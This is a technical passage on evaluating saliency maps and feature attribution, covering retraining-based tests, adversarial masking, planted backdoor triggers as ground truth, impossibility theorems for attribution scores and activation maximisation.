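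On photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels and no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring a single map gave a small improvement. Since squaring changes the ranking of pixels only by ignoring signs, this improvement must come from treating strongly negative pixels as important. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the much larger gain from squaring and averaging together.

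ROAR takes a lot of computation. The study covered 18 variants of the methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. With five networks for each, it took 2,700 training runs. ROAR also evaluates a method as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular map is right.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. Testing several levels of removal helps separate these cases, because accuracy should fall suddenly once the last copy of the information is removed.

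### What retraining measures instead

The retrained network can learn from the shape or position of the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which the network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so step 2 removes it and leaves a hole in the same place. The new network can then get the answer from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

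Their solution, called ROAD, fills the hole with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels so that its outline is hard to detect. They report that this makes rankings of methods depend much less on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. They also found that skipping retraining with ROAD changes the results little and saves up to 99 per cent of the computation.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another flaw in ROAR. A blur applied to a finished map has no access to the model, so it can't add information about the model and shouldn't systematically improve the map's score. Yet in 76 of 81 comparisons a mild blur lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement under ROAR. Another smoothing filter did so in 74. With ROAD the counts were 78 and 76, so hiding the outline of the removed region does not solve this problem.

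Blurring makes the removed pixels clump together. A clump destroys more of the picture than the same number of scattered pixels, because a network can infer the values of scattered pixels from their neighbours. Song and colleagues showed this on photographs of birds with two removal patterns that do not depend on the model. When they removed half of each image as scattered random pixels, a retrained network was right 71 per cent of the time. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28 per cent.

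This makes Hooker and colleagues' positive result less impressive. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Their random baseline also removed scattered pixels. A fairer baseline for a map with large blotches would be random blotches. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect in its own ROAR test, where smoothing its maps made them perform as well as Grad-CAM's.

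Even without clumping, ROAR can give the wrong map a better score. In a simplified version of Song and colleagues' counterexample, the correct label always equals the first of two pixels, but a badly trained model relies on the second, which is pure noise. A faithful map marks the second pixel. If we remove it, a new network can still predict the label from the first, so ROAR gives the map the worst possible score. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect score, even though it does not depend on the model. ROAR measures which pixels carry information about the label, and these match the pixels the model uses only if the model has learned the task well, which people debugging a model often doubt.

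### Adversarial Information Masking

In *AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking), Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) replace features of the input with values from an adversarial copy, which differs from the original by a limited amount that raises the model's error. They set the limit so that accuracy on full copies falls to about chance. The test replaces features in two orders, once starting with those the map ranks highest and once with those it ranks lowest. A good map should produce a large gap between the two accuracy curves. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time on intact inputs and 10 per cent on full copies, and replacing half of the features leaves 30 per cent in the first order and 80 per cent in the second, the gap at that point, as a fraction of the accuracy lost on full copies, is (0.8 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.625.

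This arrangement provides a check on the test itself. With a random map, the two curves should coincide on average, so any average gap must come from how the test replaces features. Hsieh and colleagues report that the gap for random maps was generally closer to zero with adversarial values than with zeros or interpolation. They also compared how consistently the two orders ranked the explanation methods, in 48 combinations of data, model and type of feature. Adversarial values gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of these, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8. The advantage came mainly from sound recordings and brain signals. On images, adversarial values were most consistent in 5 combinations and interpolation in 4.

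The choice of replacement also changed which method scored best. For images, a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM scored best on the adversarial test, while Grad-CAM itself did on the other two. For sound spectrograms, a different method scored best on each of the three tests.

This approach also has drawbacks. It requires gradients, so most outside auditors can't use it. An adversarial copy is an unusual input, even if it looks normal. And because the model's gradient determines the copy, the test might favour gradient maps, although the plain gradient was the least faithful method in the image examples from Hsieh and colleagues. They acknowledge that they have not tried the test on transformers or in settings where the relevant features are known.

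### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a psychology method for checking whether different examiners give the same person similar marks. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks the explanation methods, and measured agreement between the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often take values below 0.65 to mean that the rankings are unreliable.

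The study used one small network, four saliency methods and an edge detector, on 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. It tested three scores. Two were versions of the deletion test, one removing the most relevant pixels first and the other the least relevant. The third removes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with that pixel's value in the map. The highest alpha in any setting was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods. A method's average score is therefore a weak predictor of whether it will produce the best map for the next image.

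The two versions of the deletion test ranked the methods in opposite orders. Gradient times input was among the best methods when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and the worst when the least relevant were deleted first. The edge detector was one of the two best in the second version, although it doesn't use the model. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this partly to replacing deleted pixels with the average colour. An edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these removes little information. Replacing all the pixels along an edge leaves the edge visible with a different contrast.

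For SHAP maps, the falls in probability from the two versions had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A good map should produce a large fall in the first version and a small one in the second, so this positive correlation means that maps tend to do badly in one version on the images where they do well in the other. This is probably because the model's confidence in some images collapses whichever pixels are removed first. If so, the scores partly measure how fragile the prediction is.

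Tomsett and colleagues stress that testing one model can show only that such scores may be unreliable, not that they always are. Loercher's later paper, *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), also describes the usual scores as possibly unreliable and proposes new ones, along with a reliability check based on psychological testing. In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (2025), Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns conclude from their experiments that existing evaluations do not compare maps fairly or meaningfully.

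A deletion score is still useful if it is reported with the scores of a random order, random blocks and an edge detector under the same fill. If a map doesn't beat these controls, its score is not evidence that it contains information about the model.

### Planting a trigger in the model

When a researcher puts a backdoor into a network, the trigger causes the wrong label, and the researcher knows where the trigger is. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See*, used this to test seven methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, feature ablation and LIME. They put backdoors into 36 VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet models for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Half of the models had one target label, triggered by a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target labels, each triggered by its own texture,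 colour or shape. The trigger was either always in the bottom right corner or in a random place.

For 100 test images, Lin and colleagues computed maps of the wrong prediction, ran an edge detector over each map and drew a rectangle around all the edges it found. The first of their two main measures was overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area shared by the rectangle and the trigger divided by the total area they cover. If both are 20-by-20-pixel squares and one is shifted sideways by 10 pixels, they share 200 pixels and together cover 600, so the overlap is 0.33. A 40-by-40-pixel square that contains the whole trigger scores even lower, at 400 / 1,600 = 0.25.

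The second measure, the recovery rate, deals with such cases. It replaces everything inside the rectangle with the original photograph and counts how often the model returns to the correct label. The table gives averages over the six single-target models for the smallest and largest triggers.

| Method | Overlap, 20 pixels | Overlap, 60 pixels | Recovery, 20 pixels | Recovery, 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
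| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 0.51 | 75% | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.43 | 80% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.32 | 67% | 47% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.48 | 76% | 70% |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.34 | 82% | 48% |
| Feature ablation | 0.34 | 0.37 | 80% | 61% |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.43 | 94% | 67% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that six of the seven methods failed to mark the whole trigger and that only LIME could uncover it. Their results support this for small triggers. LIME also had the best recovery rate in 14 of the 18 models with eight targets, often 100 per cent. But with the largest square triggers it recovered only two-thirds of the images, fewer than the plain gradient. When the eight triggers differed in shape, LIME's overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18 even though recovery was at least 75 per cent, presumably because its rectangles covered much more than the trigger.

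Some of the failures have simple causes. Occlusion moves its window in fixed steps, so it can easily miss a trigger that does not line up with them. On VGG-16, its overlap with the largest trigger was 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner but 0.10 when it was placed at random. The plain gradient on VGG-16 tended to mark only the outline of large triggers.

Marking only part of a trigger is less clearly a mistake, because the researcher knows where the square is but not which of its pixels the network uses. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the rectangle covered nearly the whole trigger, yet the few pixels outside it still produced the wrong label. A map that marked only those pixels would have described the network well but scored badly on overlap. A low recovery rate is ambiguous for a similar reason. The map may correctly mark one part of the trigger that is enough to produce the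 wrong label, while another such part remains in the image.

### Why guided backpropagation does well here

Guided backpropagation had a higher overlap than Grad-CAM in 31 of the 36 models, although it did far worse in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests.

Part of the reason is Grad-CAM's low resolution. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard image. If Grad-CAM marked exactly one cell and the smallest trigger lay entirely inside it, the overlap would be only 0.39. The recovery rate does not penalise a map for marking too much, and Grad-CAM had the higher recovery rate in 10 of the 12 ResNet-50 models. For small triggers in the corner, Grad-CAM had an overlap of 0.16 and a recovery rate of 100 per cent, compared with 0.50 and 67 per cent for guided backpropagation.

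The shape of the trigger may also help guided backpropagation, which reproduces sharp edges like those of a plain square stuck onto a photograph. Lin and colleagues also used an edge detector to draw their rectangles. Showing the same stamped photographs to a network without a backdoor would be a useful control. If the method marks the square there too, its overlap score reflects how conspicuous the square is. Lin and colleagues' scores come only from backdoored models, so they can't rule this out.

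A randomisation test measures whether a map depends on the model's weights, and a planted trigger measures whether the map marks the right place. A program that always marked the most unusual patch in an image would do very well on photographs stamped with a trigger, without using the model at all. The noise program from the previous section passes the randomisation test but would never find a trigger. A method therefore needs to pass both tests. Guided backpropagation has passed only the easier half of the trigger test.

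### Networks with known reasoning

Researchers can design the data, instead of changing the model, so that they know which features should matter. Zhou, Booth and colleagues modified datasets to do this and found deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and rationales (short extracts of a text meant to justify a prediction). The approach assumes that the trained network uses the features the researchers intended, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that it may not. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and near the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training data while ignoring the objects in the centre, so a faithful map would have left them out and looked wrong.

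They therefore set the weights of a network by hand. It has 17 layers and counts the pixels of certain colours to find the most common one. To recognise a colour value N, it uses the step

s(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

which is 1 for whole numbers above i and 0 for the others. The difference s(x, N − 1) − s(x, N) is then 1 only if x equals N. For N = 5, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1 and an input of 7 gives 1 − 1 = 0. The network runs this check on the red, green and blue values of each pixel and counts the pixels that pass all three. Every pixel of a relevant colour matters equally, so the correct map is known exactly.

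The results depended heavily on settings. A map passed if its F₁ score, which combines how much of the map falls on relevant pixels with how many of those pixels it covers, was at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). Occlusion showed the same pattern. Few users would distinguish between these two baselines. Whether LIME passed depended on the program that divided the image into superpixels. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed for evidence in favour of a class, which is all it is designed to show.

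Because the correct map is known, Zhang, Li and colleagues could also check the deletion and insertion tests themselves. They ranked the saliency methods by each test and compared these rankings with the ranking by true accuracy. They did this with both the plain network and a version that behaves unpredictably on colours outside its training data, as real networks may. Sensitivity-N, the third test in the table, removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their scores.

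| Test | Rank correlation with the truth, plain network | With unpredictable behaviour on new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the second network, the insertion ranking was essentially unrelated to the truth. This is direct evidence for the confound that Hooker and colleagues set out to remove, and it supports preferring deletion to insertion. The evidence is limited because a hand-built colour counter is far simpler than a trained classifier, and Zhang, Li and colleagues did not study transformers.

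### Spurious cues that nobody is looking for

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of its scans. Finding such cues is one of the main uses of saliency maps. Tests in which researchers plant the cue themselves make this look easier than it is, because the researchers know what to look for and can compute how much the map overlaps with it, while a developer has only the map.

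Hsieh and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Adebayo and three co-authors whose title states its conclusion: *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. Someone who already suspects the tag hardly needs a map, because they can test the suspicion by covering the tag. But a person with no such suspicion may take a bright spot near the edge of a scan for noise, especially if the map also marks the lung. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a bright yellow square on a photograph of a harvester made the model answer "tench", a kind of fish, but the map marked the hay. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor might have concluded that the model confused hay with something in its pictures of fish.

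Many cues, like the sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, have no location. If one hospital's scanner produces slightly brighter images and that hospital treats sicker patients, brightness predicts illness, but no region of a pixel map can represent the brightness.

A test of whether a method can detect a model's reliance on a spurious cue should also include models that do not use the cue. If the method marks the cue in those models too, marking it in the others is weak evidence that they rely on it. The people reading the maps should not know which models use the cue or what it might be.

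### What a planted cause can't show

Planted triggers are usually much stronger than natural causes. A successful backdoor overrides the rest of the image, so the prediction has one dominant cause in one place. An ordinary prediction of "dog" may depend on fur, ears, a lead and the grass. Some of these can replace each other, and some matter only in combination. Occlusion can find a single decisive square but still give a score of zero to each of two redundant regions, as it did for the two-pixel function. Success with triggers therefore doesn't show that a method can measure how much each of several weak causes contributes.

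Failure is more informative than success, because a method that misses a single patch that determines the label, even with its best settings and on a measure that allows for its resolution, is unlikely to find fainter evidence. But a planted patch is unusual, and a network may process it differently from natural features, so the method might not fail on every ordinary image.

Researchers can make the planted cause more realistic by weakening it until it changes only some predictions, by spreading it over the image, or by planting two cues, either of which is enough on its own. For a medical model, they could add an artificial tag to the scans of one class, train a copy of the model on those scans and measure how often the tag changes the prediction. If the map highlights the tag only when the tag changes nearly every prediction, the real model may still rely on a weaker cue of the same kind,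 even if its map shows none.

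## Deciding what may be inferred from an attribution score

A feature's Integrated Gradients score does not reliably show whether raising the feature will raise or lower the model's output. Many people would conclude from a score of −0.64, for example, that raising the feature lowers the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than a guess, even if the software has computed the score exactly.

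### The user's question as a hypothesis test

The theorem concerns how the output would change if one feature moved by at most δ and the others stayed fixed. Two common tasks depend on knowing this. In algorithmic recourse, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would help. In spurious-feature detection, a developer wants to know whether the output responds to a spurious cue, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

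Bilodeau and colleagues treat such a question as a hypothesis test. For recourse, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how well this works:

- specificity, the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true;
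- sensitivity, the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true.

Sensitivity and specificity are both worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Guessing without the scores always gives a specificity of 1 minus the sensitivity.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, averaged if there are several baselines. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP have both properties.

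The theorem also makes two assumptions. Part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough. It must include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. Then, for any rule the user might apply to the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

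which is no better than guessing.

### Three models with one score

The proof works by changing a model far from the input. For example, f(x) = x² − x has slope 2x − 1, which is 1 at x = 1, so the output rises with x there. Suppose the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The output is −0.16 at 0.8 and 1.44 at −0.8, an average of 0.64. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to be the output at x = 1 minus this average, which is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64, so the score is negative even though the output is rising at the input.

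Two other models get the same score:

| Model | Near x = 1 | Output at 0.8 | Output at −0.8 | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − x | Rises | −0.16 | 1.44 | −0.64 |
| 1 − x for x ≥ 0, 1 − 0.1x for x < 0 | Falls | 0.2 | 1.08 | −0.64 |
| 0 for x ≥ 0, −1.6x for x < 0 | Flat | 0 | 1.28 | −0.64 |

The last two models are small ReLU networks. To build such a model, we can choose any behaviour near x = 1 and then adjust the output at −0.8 until we get the score we want. We can also change the score while keeping the behaviour. For example, if the last model's slope below zero is 1.6 instead of −1.6, its score becomes 0.64, but the model stays flat near x = 1. With more features, linearity lets us repeat the construction for each one separately.

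The theorem follows because, if a rising model and a falling model have the same score, the user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability r for both. The specificity is then at most 1 − r and the sensitivity at most r, so their sum is at most 1.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) finds the same weakness in a version of SHAP that uses a single baseline. That version runs the model only on mixtures of the input and the baseline, so changing the model's output on other inputs can change which features matter without changing any score.

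The impossibility theorem concerns what a user can infer from an attribution score. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that attribution methods must disagree with each other, but in the example every complete method gives the same score, −0.64, and the inference from it still fails.

### Positive, negative and zero scores

Positive scores are no more reliable than negative ones. With the same baseline, x − x² gets a score of 0.64 at x = 1, where its output falls as x increases. A score of zero also does not show that a feature is unimportant. The model 2.78x² − x gets a score of almost zero at x = 1, where its slope is about 4.6.

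The size of a score can also be misread. Sarpong and Commey list claims made in applied papers, including that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. But for x² − x, increasing x from 1 to 2 raises the output by 2, while the score is −0.64. Other papers claimed that a feature caused the prediction, or that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. Both claims need assumptions about how the data arose, which an attribution method does not supply.

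Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. The theorem shows that the scores did not guarantee this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. Strictly, the theorem may not apply here, because it covers continuous features, whereas a trial either uses a criterion or does not. Bilodeau and colleagues say it could extend to features with more than a few values, but a criterion has only two.

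However, the same failure occurs with yes-or-no features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), the value of x₁ alone guarantees the output, so changing x₂ has no effect.

SHAP nevertheless gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25. The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. It rises to 1 if we fix x₁ = 1, to 1.25 if we fix x₂ = 1, and to 1 if we fix both. Fixing x₁ therefore raises the average by 0.25 if we fix it first and lowers it by 0.25 if we fix it second, and the mean of these two changes is zero. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such cases exist among yes-or-no functions for every even number of features from four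 upwards.

### How often the sign is wrong

These examples show that wrong inferences are possible but not how common they are. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider random models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models. For n = 2 and the baseline ±0.8, the slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when a is above 2.78. About 31 per cent of values of a fall between these two thresholds.

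This result depends on the baseline more than its statement suggests. The stated condition is only that the average of Xⁿ, where X is the baseline value, lies between 1/2 and 1, but the proof also assumes that the average of X is zero. A single baseline of 0.8 meets the stated condition for n = 2, because 0.8² = 0.64, but it gives the wrong sign only for a between 0.5 and 0.56, or about 2 per cent of models. A baseline of 0, which does not meet the condition, gives the wrong sign for about 15 per cent. The failure rate can therefore be high or low even in this very simple family of models, and a user cannot determine it from the scores.

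### The experiments

Training might produce only models for which the scores are informative, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They used five tabular datasets, on wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone, and three image datasets, of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. For each dataset they trained 10 networks with different seeds and picked 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time to 20 values within 10 per cent of its range on either side of the original value, and recorded the output.

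Bilodeau and colleagues took the correct answers from these outputs. In the recourse task, the correct direction was the one with the higher average output. In the spurious-feature task, a feature counted as influential if moving it produced more variation in the output than 80 per cent of similar changes in a reference sample did. They then tried to recover these answers from the attribution scores, using 40 cut-offs.

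SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, but only on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all five methods were close to chance. The results were similar when the features moved by anything from 1 to 50 per cent of their range.

The poor results on images show that the score of a single pixel is a poor guide to what happens when that pixel changes. They do not show that saliency maps fail to locate important regions, because the experiment scored individual pixels, 10 for each test, and a single pixel usually has very little effect on the output. The software also computed SHAP scores for images by hiding groups of pixels, which suits a question about regions better than one about a single pixel.

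### What the scores can answer

The theorem describes a worst case. A single pair of models with the same score is enough to prove it, and training may rarely produce such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the structure of real data and training could make the scores more useful, but the experiments give little reason to expect this for SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Anyone who relies on that possibility should compare the scores with measured changes in their own model's output.

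Another reply is that the theorem does not cover every method. The plain gradient is not complete, and it correctly gives the slope of 1 in the example. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to tell whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature. They state the result with one neighbourhood size for a whole class of models, but in their proof they choose the size separately for each model. No single size works if the class includes models whose gradients change arbitrarily fast.

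In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. They prove that gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, even if the functions' steepness is limited. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. For example, if the slope is 1 at x = 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit, then moving x to 1.1 must raise the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. The function x² − x meets both conditions, and its output rises by 0.11.

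The same study finds that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees of limited depth. Its standard for "informative" is weak, since an explanation meets it even if it restricts the predictions only in a tiny region. The results are for tabular data, but they suggest that an explanation should come with evidence of how stable the model is near the input.

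Complete methods do correctly perform a different task, which is dividing the difference between an output and its baseline value among the features. In the example, the score of −0.64 is correct because the output at x = 1 is 0.64 lower than its average at ±0.8. In Létoffé and colleagues' example, the scores of 0 and 0.25 add up to the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.75. Létoffé and colleagues call these scores misleading, which they are if the reader wants to know what guarantees the output. They are legitimate for someone who has chosen the average output as the reference and accepts SHAP's rule for dividing the difference.

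### Changing the axioms

If the usual axioms lead to scores that people misread, different axioms might help. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual ones are too restrictive. They consider methods that are complete and linear and give a score of zero to any feature the model ignores. For smooth models, the scores must then take the form

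φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + remainder

where x′ is the baseline, x₀ is any chosen point and ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication. If the scores do not jump when the model changes slightly, the curvature of the model limits the size of the remainder. For a linear model the remainder is zero, and the formula is gradient times input, measured from the baseline.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude from this that such methods inherit the problems of gradient times input, but the result is weak for strongly curved models. For f(x) = x² − x at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, gradient times input gives 1, while every complete method gives f(1) − f(0) = 0. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners, but as the smoothing gets finer, the curvature at a corner grows without limit, and so does the bound on the remainder.

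Their alternative keeps only linearity. They start with the simplest possible model, which outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, and decide what scores its features should get. They then approximate a continuous model by a weighted sum of such rectangles and add up the scores. For two features between 0 and 1, one natural starting choice leads to

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other feature takes every value equally often. Other starting choices reproduce existing attribution methods.

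We also cannot answer the recourse question from these scores. If the model is f = x₁ and x₁ = 0.5, x₁ and x₂ both get a score of 0.5, although the model ignores x₂. They get the same scores if the model is f = 1 − x₁, although its output falls as x₁ rises.

Létoffé and colleagues instead keep the Shapley formula but change the value function v. They set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and to 0 otherwise. In their example, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. A feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant, meaning that no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction includes it. A zero therefore does show that changing this feature alone cannot change the prediction. However, the scores are never negative, so they don't show which way to change a feature to get a different prediction.

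Checking every input is infeasible for complex models, so Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, checks only a sample, and its guarantee covers only that sample. They compared nuSHAP's five highest-ranked features with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on handwritten digits. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 for the digits. The researchers describe these results as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises. The comparison also can't show which ranking is more useful, because it measures only how much the two rankings differ.

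*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, whatever method produces it. Completeness here is a property of the ranking, not of the sum of the scores. The computer-checked proof needs only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. Choosing other axioms therefore changes which questions a score can answer, and users still have to choose a method that suits their question.

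### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose that every study using attribution scores should report ten things, which they present as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard:

- About the question: the model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the map was prepared for display; and the baseline.
- About the method: what stands in for an absent feature; the path or sampling scheme; which axioms hold; and the number of steps or samples, with the random seeds and the approximation error.
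- About the evidence: the result of a randomisation test; a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability; and any known failures that could affect the result.

They fill in the list for two examples to show that it need not take long. One explains a ResNet-50 logit with Integrated Gradients, using a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline and 200 steps along a straight path. They report an integration error below 1 per cent and warn that images along the path may be unlike ordinary photographs.

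The checklist would prevent many of the problems in the earlier sections, such as maps published without a baseline, but not the false inferences described in this section. An author could report all ten items correctly for x² − x and still conclude from −0.64 that raising x lowers the output. A useful eleventh item would be the author's claim about the model's behaviour, with the result of a direct test of that claim.

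### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough inputs to answer it. For the recourse question in the example, we can compare the outputs just above x = 1 with those just below it. Four runs are enough to distinguish the three models that had the same score:

| Model near x = 1 | x = 0.9 | x = 0.95 | x = 1.05 | x = 1.1 |
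|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Falls | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few runs could miss a narrow peak between the tested values. To rule this out, we need a limit L on how much the output can change per unit of input. Suppose L is 1 and we want to know whether raising a feature by up to δ = 0.05 ever raises the output by ε = 0.01. We try n random values in this range and answer yes if any output is above its starting value. This never gives a false alarm for a model whose output never rises. If the output does rise by ε somewhere in the range, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting it as

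sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With these numbers, each run has a 0.4 chance of success, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The formula does not account for peaks at the edge of the range, where only half as many values are close enough to detect them. The chance per run there is 0.2, and it takes 11 runs to pass 90 per cent. Evenly spaced values work better than random ones. Three are certain to detect any such peak, because no point in the range is more than 0.0084 from the nearest one.

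The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change independently. For 10 pixels of a watermark, the chance per run is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a sensitivity of over 90 per cent. If the peak is at the edge of the range for all 10 pixels, the chance falls to 0.2¹⁰, and the same sensitivity would take more than 22 million runs.

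Treating the whole watermark as one feature that fades in or out takes much less computation, only a few runs per image, but the result then applies only to that way of changing the watermark. The guarantee also depends on L, which is hard to determine for a deep network, so in practice developers may have to settle for testing many values on many images.

Direct testing finds only the cues that someone thinks to test. A developer can use a saliency map to get ideas for what to test, as long as they base the conclusion on the test and not on the map.

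## Making a picture of what a unit responds to

Activation maximisation makes a picture of what a unit responds to, and is another source of ideas for what to test. The basic procedure is short, but it needs several additions to produce recognisable pictures for a deep network, and each addition affects what the picture shows.

### The algorithm

1. Choose the unit: a neuron at one position, a whole channel, a direction or a class logit.
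2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation a with respect to the pixels, and subtract the gradient of a penalty R that is large for unnatural images.
4. Move the image a small step ε in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, or until the activation is high enough.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

x ← x + ε · (∂a/∂x − ∂R/∂x)

Training a network works in much the same way, but it changes the weights and leaves the images alone.

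Suppose a unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the penalty is 0.5·|x|², half the sum of the squared pixel values. The gradient of the activation is always (3, 4) and the gradient of the penalty is x, so a step of size 0.5 adds 0.5·((3, 4) − x) to the image. From (0, 0), the image moves to (1.5, 2), then to (2.25, 3), and approaches (3, 4). Without the penalty, it would move by (1.5, 2) at every step and never stop. The final image takes the ratio between its pixels from the unit, but its overall brightness depends on the penalty. Doubling the penalty halves the final image to (1.5, 2).

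The same procedure works on vision transformers, which have no channels in the usual sense. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) pick one position in the list of numbers that describes each token and combine the values at that position across all the tokens.

### Why the first result is usually noise

For a given penalty, a linear unit has only one best image, but a unit in a deep network is strongly activated by a vast number of images, most of which don't look like anything recognisable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* shows a picture, made without any penalty, that a network classified as "bell pepper", although a person sees only fine-grained noise.

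One reason is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in an image has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by about 15. The resulting pattern of pluses and minuses will usually look like noise, and the objective does not favour a picture of an object over it.

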